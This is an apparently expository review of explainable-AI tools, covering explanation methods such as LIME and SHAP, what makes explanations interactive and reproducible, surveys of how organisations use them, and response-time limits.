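# Explainability as an information systems problem: why interactive explanation tools fail in practice

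## What an interactive explanation system is

An interactive explanation system is the combination of software, stored data and people that lets someone ask a series of questions about a machine-learning model and rely on the answers. The answers come from explanation methods, which are algorithms that take a model, and usually one input, and return an account of the model's behaviour. That behaviour depends on many numbers, sometimes billions, fitted to data, and even the model's builders can learn little from those numbers about why it refused a loan or missed a tumour. Explainable artificial intelligence is the field that tries to explain to people what these models do, and its researchers have developed many explanation methods. Organisations have been slow to build interactive systems around them.

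*X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) briefly describes a hypothetical engineer who is debugging a medical model with LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions. To make the example concrete, suppose that the model sorts photographs of skin into harmless and suspicious, and that it has classified a melanoma as harmless. The engineer wants to know which part of the photograph led to that result. LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with a random selection of patches greyed out, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the model's output from the patches left visible, with copies close to the original counting for more. The patches with the largest weights become the explanation, and in this example they cover a ruler beside the mole.

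Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Inception, Google's image-recognition network. Explaining a prediction of a random forest, which pooled the votes of 1,000 decision trees, took them under three seconds on a laptop. Newer hardware reduces both times, but each explanation still requires many runs of the model. The engineer now wants to crop out the ruler and try again, then look at ten similar photographs, and has to wait for each explanation.

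A heat map saved last month for the same photograph highlighted the mole instead of the ruler. The team has retrained the model twice since then, and the saved file doesn't record which version produced the heat map. A second explanation method might resolve the discrepancy, but the engineer wrote every step of the code around LIME's inputs and outputs, so adding another method means rebuilding most of it. A doctor would also like to see past patients with similar lesions, and an auditor would like evidence about the model as a whole, but the set-up serves only one person at a time.

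The answers are slow partly because LIME runs the model many times for each explanation, and a method that needed only one run would keep the wait short. The engineer would still face the missing version record, the rebuilding and the limit to one user with any other method.

### The main kinds of explanation

LIME produces a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. The features might be patches of a photograph, or income and missed payments in a loan application. For the loan application, LIME would make many randomly altered copies, run the model on each one, and fit a weighted sum of the features to the resulting scores.

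Another well-known attribution, the Shapley value, comes from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to the output over all orders in which features could be added. Suppose a bank's model gives ten points to an applicant who has both a permanent job and a guarantor, and nothing for either alone. Whichever feature is added second contributes all ten points, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature five. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, a family of methods and a software library that compute or estimate Shapley values for model outputs. They proved that no other attribution of this additive form has three properties at once: the feature values, together with a base value, sum to the model's output; an absent feature gets zero; and a feature's value never falls when the model changes so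 that the feature contributes more.

Most models cannot run with a feature simply missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from background data, the reference examples against which it measures the attribution. For a model that is a plain weighted sum of independent features, the result is short enough to do by hand:

φᵢ = wᵢ (xᵢ − average of xᵢ in the background data)

where φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, wᵢ its weight and xᵢ its value for this applicant. Take an invented scoring rule of 2 points for every £10,000 of income, minus 3 points for every missed payment. An applicant with £30,000 and one missed payment scores 3. If the background is all applicants, who average £40,000 and half a missed payment, then income gets 2 × (3 − 4) = −2 and the missed payment gets −3 × (1 − 0.5) = −1.5. Together they account for the gap between this applicant's 3 and the average score of 6.5.

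A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input that would have changed the decision, so unlike an attribution, it shows the applicant what to do next. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example, in which a bank refuses someone with an income of £30,000 and adds that £45,000 would have brought an offer. Several such changes usually exist, and the smallest may be useless, for instance if it concerns something the person cannot alter, so the paper suggests offering a varied set.

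Another approach traces a prediction back to the training data. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how a prediction would change if one training example were removed. For a refused loan, the most influential examples might be a handful of old defaults by borrowers in the same trade. Retraining the model without each past loan in turn would give exact answers but take far too long, so Koh and Liang use the curvature of the training loss to estimate how much the model's parameters would change. They tested the method on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. For the 500 training examples with the largest estimated influence, the estimates closely matched the results of retraining.

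Concept-based methods explain a model using ideas that may not correspond to any single input feature. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a method in which the user collects examples of a concept, such as striped things, and a simple classifier learns to distinguish the model's internal activity on those examples from its activity on random ones. The classifier provides a direction inside the model that represents the concept. For zebras, the concept's score is the share of zebra pictures for which a small step in the "striped" direction raises the model's output for "zebra". Because even a meaningless set of pictures yields some direction, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose scores are inconsistent. A bank could in principle apply the method to seasonal earnings by collecting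 applications from people who have them, even though the form has no field for that. The result would describe refusals in general, not the decision about one applicant.

No single kind of explanation serves everyone. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) use the example of a bank where a loan officer checks a recommendation against similar past applicants, a rejected applicant wants to know which few factors to change, and an executive wants a simplified picture of the whole model. They match each of these people to a different algorithm. The doctor and the auditor in the skin-photograph case also need different kinds of explanation.

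### What makes an explanation interactive

Arya and colleagues call an explanation static if it does not change in response to feedback from the person receiving it, and interactive if that person can drill down or request other types of explanation until satisfied. Sokol and Flach, whose 2020 definition appears in *ReasonX* (2026), want users to be able to "tweak, tune and personalise" the content. For Labarta and colleagues, an explanation is interactive when users' actions in response to it "can change which model or explanation is shown, compared, or tested". This last definition is the most useful here because one can check it by looking at the software, without asking whether users are satisfied.

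Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, imagine a user questioning an explanation system about a classifier that tells dogs from fish. The classifier correctly labels a picture as a fish. The user asks for an explanation and gets one from LIME, which seems to put too much weight on the background. The user then uses influence functions to find the training pictures that most influenced the result, and sees that they contain sea anemones but also that the classifier appears to recognise a clownfish. Finally, the user erases the background and submits the picture again. This exchange requires an attribution method, a search through the training data and a new prediction with its own explanation, all for one picture and within a few minutes if the user is to keep track.

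*ReasonX* is a working example of a narrower kind of interactive explanation system. Its users can add and withdraw constraints on the explanations it produces, so a rejected applicant could hold age fixed and look only at changes that leave it the same. Users may also correct what they find. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) separates inspecting an explanation from correcting it. The difference matters to engineers because a user who corrects a label and triggers retraining produces a new model, to which the earlier explanations no longer apply.

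The definitions include some systems with very little interaction. In the interfaces covered by *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* (2024), the most common form of interaction was giving the software instructions (37.7%), which often meant only clicking "Next" through a fixed sequence of explanations. Only 3.5% of the surveyed publications used conversation. A "Next" button counts as interactive on a literal reading of Labarta and colleagues, because it changes which explanation appears. But it needs only a few stored pictures, whereas changing an income requires running the model and the explanation method again, which is where the engineering difficulties begin. Even when such minimal cases count as interactive, static explanations still predominate, according to *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025).

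### Methods, toolkits, interfaces and systems

People often use "explanation tool" for four different things. A method is an algorithm, such as LIME. A toolkit is a software library that gathers several methods behind one programming interface. Arya and colleagues describe IBM's toolkit, AI Explainability 360, which began with eight methods and two measures of explanation quality and concentrates on static explanations. An explanation interface is the part of a tool where people see and manipulate explanations. In *Human-XAI Interaction*, Chromik and Butz (2021) trace the separation of model and interface to a research programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, which treated building an explainable model and communicating with its user as two stages of work. An explanation system is everything used to compute, store, govern and present explanations.

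A toolkit would have helped the engineer working with the skin photographs try a second method, but it would not have recorded which model version was used for last month's heat map or stopped the auditor from opening files that only the doctor should see.

Explanation methods, interfaces and systems are hard to tell apart in practice. For example, a hospital dashboard might show a heat map that refreshes every night. An explanation method produces the map, and the dashboard is a static interface. Letting the doctor zoom in would not make it interactive, because the numbers on the screen stay the same, but letting the doctor pick a second patient for comparison would. Even a static dashboard can have a proper system behind it, depending on things the doctor cannot see, such as whether the nightly job stores the model version with each map and who has permission to open it.

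A chatbot that describes SHAP values is harder to classify. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023) studies free-form conversation about static explanations. The conversation is interactive and may well help people understand, but the explanation remains static as long as the chatbot only rephrases existing numbers. Suppose the applicant types, "What if I earned £40,000?" If the software reruns the model with the new income and recomputes the attribution, the explanation has become interactive. If the chatbot instead composes a plausible reply from the old numbers, the applicant gets a guess about the model and may be unable to tell this from the screen.

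An engineer using an explanation toolkit in a programming notebook can change anything and rerun it. For one person who writes code, this is about as interactive as explanation gets. But it is not a system, because a colleague who needs the result next month may not be able to find the settings or the model that produced it.

"System" here means an information system, which consists of people, tasks, data, software and rules that work together to collect, store, process and pass on information. Scholars do not agree on a definition. *Defining Information Systems as Work Systems* (Alter, 2008) lists several and proposes another, which distinguishes an information system from its technology and includes systems that use no computer. By that definition, the hospital's explanation system includes the auditor, the rule about which patients' images the auditor may see, and the practice of recording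 model versions, even if on paper.

Labarta and colleagues argue that explainability should be treated as an information systems problem. They say organisations now lack a way to build complete explanation systems more than they lack explanation methods, and that each action an interface offers its users places demands on the computation, storage and controls behind it. They propose an architecture to meet those demands, but they have tried it in only one implementation and acknowledge that its benefit to system designers is still unvalidated.

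### What an explanation depends on

The puzzle of the two heat maps has a general form. An explanation depends on six things: the model version, the input, the background data, the method, its settings and the random seed, which is the number that fixes a program's random choices. In symbols,

E = m(f, x, B, θ, s)

where E is the explanation, m the method, f the model version, x the input, B the background data, θ the settings and s the seed. Keep all six the same and the explanation should come out the same, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Change any one and it may change.

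An explanation can change with the model version as well as with the input. A team may retrain on the same data with the same code and regard the result as the same model, but its explanations can differ. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) reports that text classifiers that differed only in their training seed gave noticeably different explanations under LIME and two other methods. The training seed is therefore part of the model version, and it is separate from the seed that the explanation method uses later.

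Changing the background data can reverse an explanation. Suppose the applicant with £30,000 and one missed payment is compared only with rejected applicants, who average £25,000 and two missed payments, instead of with all applicants. Income now gets 2 × (3 − 2.5) = +1 and the missed payment gets −3 × (1 − 2) = +3. Both features counted against the applicant before and now count in favour, although the model and the application are the same. Both calculations are correct, because the first explains a score below the average applicant's and the second explains a score above the average rejected applicant's. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) demonstrates the influence of the background with a simple linear model, for which a background of zeros and a background of 100 random points between 0 and 10 gave drastically different SHAP values. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*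 (2021) sensibly concludes that the background should follow from the comparison the user has in mind, and that nobody can interpret the values without access to the background.

Some methods use no background data, so that slot stays empty or holds something else. With photographs, for example, LIME needs something to put in place of a missing patch. Ribeiro and colleagues grey the patch out, while Lundberg and Lee describe a version that substitutes an average of the neighbouring pixels.

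The choice of method matters even when the methods are closely related. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and SHAP fit the same form of explanation but weight the altered copies differently. They also showed that LIME's usual weights, which its designers chose by rule of thumb, do not recover the Shapley values. LIME users also choose how many copies to make, how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance from the original, and how many features to report. In the image experiments in *SAM* (2020), LIME's heat maps were highly sensitive to the number of copies and often changed with the random seed.

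LIME's explanations can differ between runs when only the random seed changes and the model and patient stay the same. *S-LIME* (2021) reports a test that ran LIME 100 times on one case from breast-cancer data, with the same 500-tree random forest, 1,000 altered copies per run and five features to report. Only three features appeared consistently, and the rest varied considerably from run to run. Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented LIME, had expected it to be fairly robust to sampling noise because copies far from the original carry little weight. Using more copies would make the explanations more stable but take longer, and it is hard to know in advance how many would be enough.

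*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) recommends fixing the seed or sampling by a deterministic rule, and notes that splitting an image into patches can add further randomness. A fixed seed makes an explanation repeatable but not more accurate. In the breast-cancer case, the fourth and fifth features would still depend on chance, even though they would be the same on every run.

For audits, Labarta and colleagues want organisations to be able to reconstruct "which model, data state, and configuration" produced an explanation. The six items specify what that requires, and the engineer needs them as much as an auditor does. The heat map moved from the mole to the ruler perhaps because retraining taught the model to rely on rulers, which would be a dangerous fault in a cancer detector, or perhaps because LIME drew a different set of random copies. To find out which, the engineer would rerun the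 old and new models on the same photograph with identical settings, over several seeds. The engineer can't run that test without a record of which model was the old one.

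## How organisations use explanation tools

The claim that explanation tools fail in practice can mean at least four things. An organisation may never deploy a tool. It may deploy one only for the engineers who build its models, so that loan officers, doctors and customers never see an explanation. Staff may receive explanations and ignore them. Or an explanation may be useful at the time but impossible to reproduce a year later, as with the melanoma heat map whose model version nobody recorded.

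These situations need different remedies. Faster computation won't help if a bank has decided not to show customers its explanations, and good records won't help a manager who cannot read a SHAP plot. There is reasonable evidence that explanations go mainly to engineers and other specialists. The evidence that people ignore them is much weaker, and researchers have barely studied whether organisations can reproduce them.

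### Early deployments

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with about fifty people from about thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanations and described what they hoped to gain from them. The findings about deployment come from the other thirty or so people, a third of whom represented non-profits such as universities and think tanks, so these findings draw on fewer companies than readers might assume from the overall figures.

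Most explanations in these organisations went to machine-learning engineers, who used them to check a model before launch. Of the eight example deployments that Bhatt and colleagues list, five were for engineers, the other three were for loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators, and none were for customers. One company had built a counterfactual tool to help people correct errors in their applications for Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme, but its listed users were engineers, who could also use it to compare the robustness of different models.

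One insurer wanted to show drivers how it priced people like them, so it used influence functions to find the past drivers who had most influenced a customer's premium. The calculation took too long to be practical. Even when the company let it finish, many of the drivers it returned were outliers whose records were so unusual that they influenced the prediction for everyone. A faster system would still have shown customers many drivers quite unlike themselves.

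Another company analysed video of drivers' faces, for instance to detect smiles. Its engineers could use the heat maps for one video to check whether the model was relying on the mouth, but they could not do this for 100 million frames. An average of the heat maps would be meaningless, because a given pixel may show a mouth in one frame and a car window in the next. An analyst can average a loan model's Shapley values only because features such as income are the same in every application. The company considered grouping similar heat maps automatically, but people would still have had to label the groups.

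Explanations of this kind were useful on a small scale. For example, they could reveal that a model trained to detect raised cheeks was relying on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. This helps explain why engineers were the main users. They can learn from a strange explanation and try to fix the model, while it only gives customers a reason to complain.

Speed was one of several reasons why companies did not show explanations to customers. The explanations often disagreed with domain experts' judgement, and some companies had experts check them first. Explanations could also leak information about the training data. Many organisations were unclear about what they wanted explanations for. One research scientist said that "higher-ups" had promoted explainability, and Bhatt and colleagues add that it sometimes became a checkbox. Their study has no more direct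 evidence that explanations went unused.

### How common explanation methods are now

By 2024, explanation methods were common in UK finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, the other main British financial regulator. Of the 118 firms that replied, 75% already used AI, and 81% of those used some explanation method. Feature importance rankings (72%) and Shapley values (64%) were the most popular, and more than half of firms used three or more methods.

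Organisations do seem to adopt explanation methods, at least in British finance, but the figures provide little information about explanation systems. A firm presumably counts as a user even if it applies a method to only one model, and the median firm had nine AI applications. The Bank did not report who read the explanations or whether anyone could ask follow-up questions. The firms were also answering their own regulators, which may have led them to overstate their use.

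*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners, published between 2019 and August 2025, and found a similar trend across a wider range of companies. In studies from before 2022, practitioners typically said that team members improvised explainability work without guidance. Studies since 2023 more often describe explicit goals, internal audits and, in healthcare and finance, staff whose job includes designing explanations with domain experts. This is the best evidence against the view that explanation tools generally fail in practice, although it comes mostly from practitioners' accounts of their own employers.

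Some organisations have no explanation system because their models are simple enough to need little explanation. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 finance professionals, most of them in Europe, between April and November 2025. Two of them said that European banking authorities did not allow black-box models in decision-making. If a bank uses a simple scorecard for this reason, its lack of an explanation system is hardly a failure.

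In other organisations, the model itself goes unused. For *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0*, a 2026 study of the chipmaker Infineon, Mević and Krivić interviewed four engineers for about 15 minutes each. One said the company had an AI tool but that it "is not used in daily work". All four wanted explanations before they would trust such a tool. Because the tool was so little used, the interviews can't show how the engineers would treat explanations if they had them.

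### Who receives the explanations

More recent interviews suggest that explanations still reach technical staff more easily than anyone else. Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, interviewed 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. The data scientists used LIME and Shapley values with technical colleagues and sometimes with lawyers. They had no standard way of explaining models to end users, so they improvised with meetings, plots and custom dashboards.

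Deng and colleagues appear to cite this study as a sign that companies have formalised their explainability work. The interviewees described formal reasons for explaining a model, including legal requirements and client demands, but half of them complained that they had no standard way of doing it. Companies may well have formally required explanations before working out how to produce them.

Nine of the 14 said that explanations had to be weighed against security or privacy. One had worked on detecting fraud in car-insurance claims, where a detailed account of why the model flagged a claim could teach fraudsters how to avoid detection. It is sensible for an insurer to show such explanations only to its investigators, so it would be wrong to count a tool as a failure just because it never reaches customers. The insurer needs a system that can give investigators and claimants different amounts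 of detail.

Explanations can also reach people outside the technical team who cannot understand them. One of Evite and colleagues' interviewees worked on a credit-scoring model that used unconventional data, such as how often people logged in to the bank's app. The business team was used to regression coefficients and could not understand the SHAP plots the interviewee showed them, so the interviewee went through the features by hand and sorted their effects into linear, inverse and complex. The bank put the model into service and, by the interviewee's account, expanded its credit-card base by 40%.

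In this case the explanation worked, but only with a person to explain the software's output to the audience. That is practical for one presentation to one team, but it would not be for a loan officer who wants to ask about a different applicant every few minutes. Another interviewee used a language model to put Shapley values into plainer words, and a third stressed that such output needs constant manual checking.

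In the most recent survey of users, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (*Position*, 2026) asked 34 people with experience of explanation methods to describe a recent project. Respondents could name more than one intended audience; 61.8% named machine-learning researchers and practitioners, 50.0% named experts in other fields, and 29.4% named non-experts. These answers suggest that engineers and researchers are no longer the only audience, but the question was about intended audiences, not actual ones, and 70.6% of the respondents worked in academia. Only six (17.6%) worked in industry.

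### What practitioners find difficult

Two of the studies counted how many people named each difficulty. Their categories differ, so the rows below match only roughly.

| Difficulty | Habiba and colleagues, 14 people | Moshkovitz and colleagues, 34 people |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining results to non-specialists or end users | 10 | 15 (44.1%) |
| Checking the quality of explanations | no such category | 15 (44.1%) |
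| Fitting explanations into existing work or systems | no such category | 13 (38.2%) |
| No standard approach, or not knowing which method to choose | 7 | 8 (23.5%) |
| Limited computing or other resources | 3 | 10 (29.4%) |

Labarta and colleagues can support their diagnosis with the 13 of 34 respondents who had trouble with workflow integration. But that answer is vague, since it could mean that two programs would not connect or that a busy doctor had no time to look at a heat map. The number is also uncertain. Even if the respondents had been a random sample of all users, 38.2% would be compatible with a true share between about 24% and 55%.

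Nine other respondents in the same survey had used only models simple enough to understand without a separate explanation method. None of them reported a shortage of computing resources or data, but three still had trouble with integration, close to the proportion in the main group. If slow methods were the main reason explanations fit badly into people's work, this group should have had less trouble with integration. This suggests that slow methods are not the main reason, although nine people are too few to prove much.

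Organisations don't seem to be held back by a lack of methods. The 34 respondents named 40 different methods between them, and only four said they had failed to find an easy ready-made implementation. More than half chose their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, while fewer than a third did so because rigorous research supported it.

Researchers still produce new methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. According to its answers, 77% of the papers offered a new method as their main contribution, 18% claimed to study interactive explanations and 11% included a study with real users. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. They left out human-computer interaction conferences,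 where user studies are more common, so the 11% figure is too low for the field as a whole.

These counts fit Labarta and colleagues' view that systems are scarcer than methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues instead conclude from them that researchers should first settle what an explanation is and how to test one. The table gives both views some support, since about as many people struggled to check explanations as struggled to fit them into their work.

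Complaints about computing are more prominent among people who work on natural language processing. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) contacted 94 specialists and interviewed 15 of them between December 2023 and September 2024. The interviewees' complaints included heavy demands on memory and processing, delays that ruled out real-time use, and unmaintained software libraries. Some also had no agreed way to judge the quality of an explanation. Dhaini and colleagues do not report how many interviewees raised each point, and they give the number from industry as ten in one place and nine in another.

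Eleven of the 15 (73%) said that the explanation methods they used were not sufficient for their goals. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 76.5% said that explanations had helped at least moderately. Both answers can be true of the same tool, because the questions were different. An engineer may find that LIME helps to locate a bug but still consider it inadequate for justifying a decision to a client, and justification was the most common goal among the people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed.

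Both percentages also depend on who agreed to take part. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. They cite earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. In their survey, 23.5% either had not checked whether the explanations were correct or had assumed they were because the results matched their expectations. Favourable opinions from these users are weak evidence that the tools worked.

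### Speed before and after launch

Evite and colleagues asked the 20 finance professionals they interviewed to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and to justify the order. They used the rankings to start a conversation and did not analyse them statistically. Most interviewees treated accuracy and compliance as conditions a system had to meet before anything else mattered. Speed and cost usually ranked lower.

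The interviewees did not necessarily value compliance over explanation, because compliance could itself require explanation. A consultant who certifies AI systems said that "you would just not get the approval" without explainability, and another interviewee needed explanations mostly for the regulator. In banking, then, some explanations are mainly for supervisors and auditors, whom the contrast between engineers and customers leaves out. Auditors can usually wait for an answer, but they need to know exactly which model it describes.

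Speed also matters more once a tool is in live use than its low ranking suggests. An interviewee involved in development was happy to start a job in the evening and collect the results the next morning, but people who worked with live systems had targets to meet. Financial crime investigators had to clear cases within one to three days, and customer-service staff had even less time. One interviewee said that if a model took an hour to respond, "I don't think anyone would use it".

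That remark is about an AI tool's answers in general, and the study contains less about delays in explanations. Investigators would probably be just as impatient with slow explanations, because waiting for them takes up the same working time. But the interviews do not establish how long people will wait for an explanation, or how many would stop using a tool if only its explanations were slow.

The change after launch also affects how to read the other studies. Engineers and researchers make up much of the samples, and engineers who check a model before release can tolerate slow methods. Only three of the 14 people Habiba and colleagues interviewed mentioned resource constraints. Loan officers, call-centre staff, or people who had abandoned an explanation tool might have mentioned them more often.

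### Missing evidence on use over time

Nearly all of this evidence consists of what people told researchers on one occasion. Of the 161 studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, three used contextual inquiry (observing and questioning people at their work), and two ran controlled experiments. In a rare follow-up, Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, but asked about the ethics of AI in general. A one-off interview can establish that a company has a dashboard, but it is a poor way to learn whether anyone still opens it after six months.

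Surveys of future users are even weaker evidence. In *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews*, Alamoudi and Solaiman (2026) asked 60 people about a proposed tool that would analyse patients' reviews of doctors and explain its conclusions. About 82% expected explanations to increase their trust, but 85% had never used anything similar. Their answers are useful to a designer but a poor guide to what people would do with the finished product.

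The findings above do not draw on usage logs from organisations' own tools, although such logs would be the obvious remedy. Researchers do collect usage logs in user studies. According to *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, they usually measure how often people click on explanations, which types they open and how long they spend on them.

Interaction logs are hard to interpret. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), a user study of a tool for assessing fairness, the logs did not correlate with participants' understanding or mental effort. Some participants hovered over details because they were curious and others because they were lost, and the logs looked the same for both. A company's click logs would have the same weakness. It would be more informative to record what users do after reading an explanation, such as whether a loan officer changes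 a decision or sends the case for review.

Without such records, the claim that people ignore explanations remains mostly an assertion. Moshkovitz and colleagues write that explanations "are often generated and discarded without guiding meaningful action", but they asked respondents how much the explanations had helped, not whether anyone had acted on them. In its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank of England planned a fourth edition of its survey for 2026. A question about who reads the explanations would provide some evidence, at least in finance, and add a good deal to the 2024 figures.

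The inability to reproduce an old explanation has received even less attention. Habiba and colleagues, Dhaini and colleagues, and Moshkovitz and colleagues do not include it in their lists of difficulties. Some indirect evidence comes from Deng and colleagues, who cite studies in which practitioners struggled to keep documentation up to date while models changed quickly. A library that nobody maintains may also stop running, and the explanations that depended on it could then no longer be reproduced. The lack of attention may be because few organisations have the problem, or because few have yet had a reason to look up an old explanation. An organisation could find out whether it has the problem by trying to reproduce a sample of last year's explanations.

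## Response time

The usual guide to how quickly software should respond comes from Jakob Nielsen, a usability consultant who published three limits in 1993 and restated them in *Progress Indicators Ease the Wait* (2026). A response within 0.1 seconds feels instant. At one second, people notice the delay but keep their train of thought. After ten seconds, their attention wanders.

According to Nielsen's *Time Scales of UX* (2024), users feel that they caused a result themselves if it appears in less than 0.1 seconds. If responses take less than a second, they try out alternatives freely. If they wait up to ten seconds, they can remember what they were doing and carry on, but after that they have to work out where they were. This matters for interactive explanations because each question tends to depend on the last answer, as in Weld and Bansal's dog-and-fish classifier example.

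A delay of half a second can change how people explore data. In *The Effects of Interactive Latency on Exploratory Visual Analysis*, Liu and Heer (2014) asked 16 people experienced in data analysis to explore two large datasets through linked charts. They added 500 milliseconds to each main operation for one of the datasets, without telling participants. With the delay, participants spent about as long on the data but looked at less of it, and they made fewer observations, generalisations and hypotheses per minute. Those who had the delay in their first session also made fewer observations in their second, which had no added delay.

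The same half-second delay affected some operations more than others. Highlighting the data under the cursor normally took 20 milliseconds, and people did it less often when it took 520 milliseconds. Zooming already took a second, and the extra delay had no clear effect on how often people zoomed.

In *The Role of Latency and Task Complexity in Predicting Visual Search Behavior*, Battle, Crouser and colleagues (2019) had online workers search for a dinosaur in a large grid of bird pictures, some of which loaded slowly. Delay affected people's search strategies mainly when hints had made the task easier, and the effect grew gradually. A wait of 1.1 seconds is therefore probably not much worse than one of 0.9. In a 1984 review, Shneiderman found that frequent users preferred responses within a second for most tasks, but that errors increased when responses were either too fast or too slow.

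None of these experiments involved model explanations. A heat map takes longer to read than a highlighted bar, so people may tolerate a longer wait for it. About one second seems a reasonable target for an explanation that changes as the user edits an income figure, and ten seconds a reasonable upper limit for one the user needs before asking the next question.

### Limits set by a transaction

A card payment needs a quick decision even when no one is watching a screen. *Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) analyses a European bank's fraud detector, which has 200 milliseconds per payment to prepare 87 input features, score the payment and produce an explanation. An explanation that took 250 milliseconds would still feel quick to a person, but it would exceed the limit.

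Mestre and colleagues rated five explanation methods on qualities such as fidelity and ease of understanding, and combined the ratings into a usefulness score. Rule extraction, which fits one simple decision tree to imitate the whole model, scored highest at 3.90, slightly ahead of SHAP at 3.82. But they excluded it from live use because it was too slow, and recommended running it weekly for compliance reports. They would use SHAP, which takes under 50 milliseconds, to explain every payment. They would use counterfactual explanations, which take about 100 milliseconds, only for the few blocked payments that customers dispute or analysts review.

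These times are typical for each method, not measured on the bank's system, and the scores depend on the researchers' own ratings. The exclusion is also questionable. Fitting the simple tree is slow, but the bank could do it overnight and then look up the matching rule for each payment almost instantly. However, the tree imitates the fraud model and might classify that payment differently. Some explanations can also wait until after the decision. A customer who disputes a blocked payment calls minutes or days later, and the bank could compute the explanation then if it had kept the payment's data and the model version.

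Generating explanations in bulk can take too long even when each one is fast. *Fast TreeSHAP* (Yang, 2021) gives an industrial example in which explaining 20 million predictions of a 400-tree random forest took 15 hours on a server with 100 processor cores. That is about 0.27 seconds on one core per prediction, which is fast enough for someone who wants a single explanation, but 15 hours is a serious delay for a marketing team that needs reasons for every customer before it can act.

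### Counting model runs

Many explanation methods treat the model as a black box and learn about it only by running it. Their response time is roughly

time ≈ number of model runs × time per run + overhead

where the overhead includes preparing the data and drawing the result.

Shapley values show how quickly the number of runs can grow. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

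where the sum covers every subset S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's average output when it has only the features in S. The difference on the right is what feature i adds to those features. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those features come before i.

In the earlier example of the permanent job and the guarantor, the job adds nothing to an empty set and ten points to a set containing the guarantor. Both terms have a weight of ½, so the job gets ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5.

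That calculation uses four subsets: neither feature, the job, the guarantor, and both. Each new feature doubles the number of subsets, because every existing subset can occur with or without it, so d features have 2^d. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, and 30 have about 1.07 billion. Each v(S) is also an average over the background data, so with 100 background rows, 30 features need about 107 billion model runs. At 0.1 milliseconds each, those runs would take four months.

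KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose estimator, uses only a sample of the feature subsets. Like LIME, it fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs, but it weights the subsets so that the sum's coefficients approach the Shapley values as the sample grows. Subsets with very few features, or nearly all of them, get the most weight.

According to the SHAP documentation, KernelSHAP by default uses 2,048 subsets of the features plus two more for each feature, or 2,108 for a model with 30 features. It runs the model on each subset once for every background row, so with 100 rows one explanation takes 210,800 model runs. At 0.1 milliseconds per run, that is 21 seconds, about twice Nielsen's upper limit of 10 seconds.

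Since version 0.47.0 of the library, KernelSHAP has also kept only the top ten features by default. An applicant with 30 features therefore gets at most ten nonzero attributions, and upgrading the library can change an explanation even if nobody has edited the code.

### Sampling fewer subsets

At 0.1 milliseconds per run, a one-second limit allows 10,000 runs. The engineer could use 100 subsets with 100 background rows, or 2,000 subsets with five rows. Using fewer subsets makes the values noisier. Sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a quarter of the subsets gives roughly twice the error. Using fewer rows changes the comparison. The documentation suggests replacing a large background with a single reference row or a few cluster centres, which is fast, but five typical applicants may represent the whole group poorly.

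Choosing subsets more carefully also reduces the number of model evaluations needed. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) compared sampling methods on census, news and bankruptcy data. To reach the same accuracy, ordinary KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 evaluations. Pairing each subset with its complement reduced this to between 250 and 1,000, and sampling feature orders in opposite pairs reduced it to between 200 and 500. Those experiments used one evaluation per subset. With 100 background rows, each subset needs 100 evaluations, so even 200 subsets would take two seconds in the loan example.

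### Methods that need fewer runs

Gradient methods use a neural network's internal calculations. They work backwards from the output to find how much it would change if the input or an inner layer changed slightly. Each pass takes about as long as a few ordinary runs of the network. Grad-CAM needs one pass. Integrated Gradients averages the results of passes on a series of images between a blank one and the original, and SmoothGrad averages the results on noisy copies. DeepSHAP passes contributions back through the network to approximate Shapley values, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it as an empirical heuristic for more complex networks.

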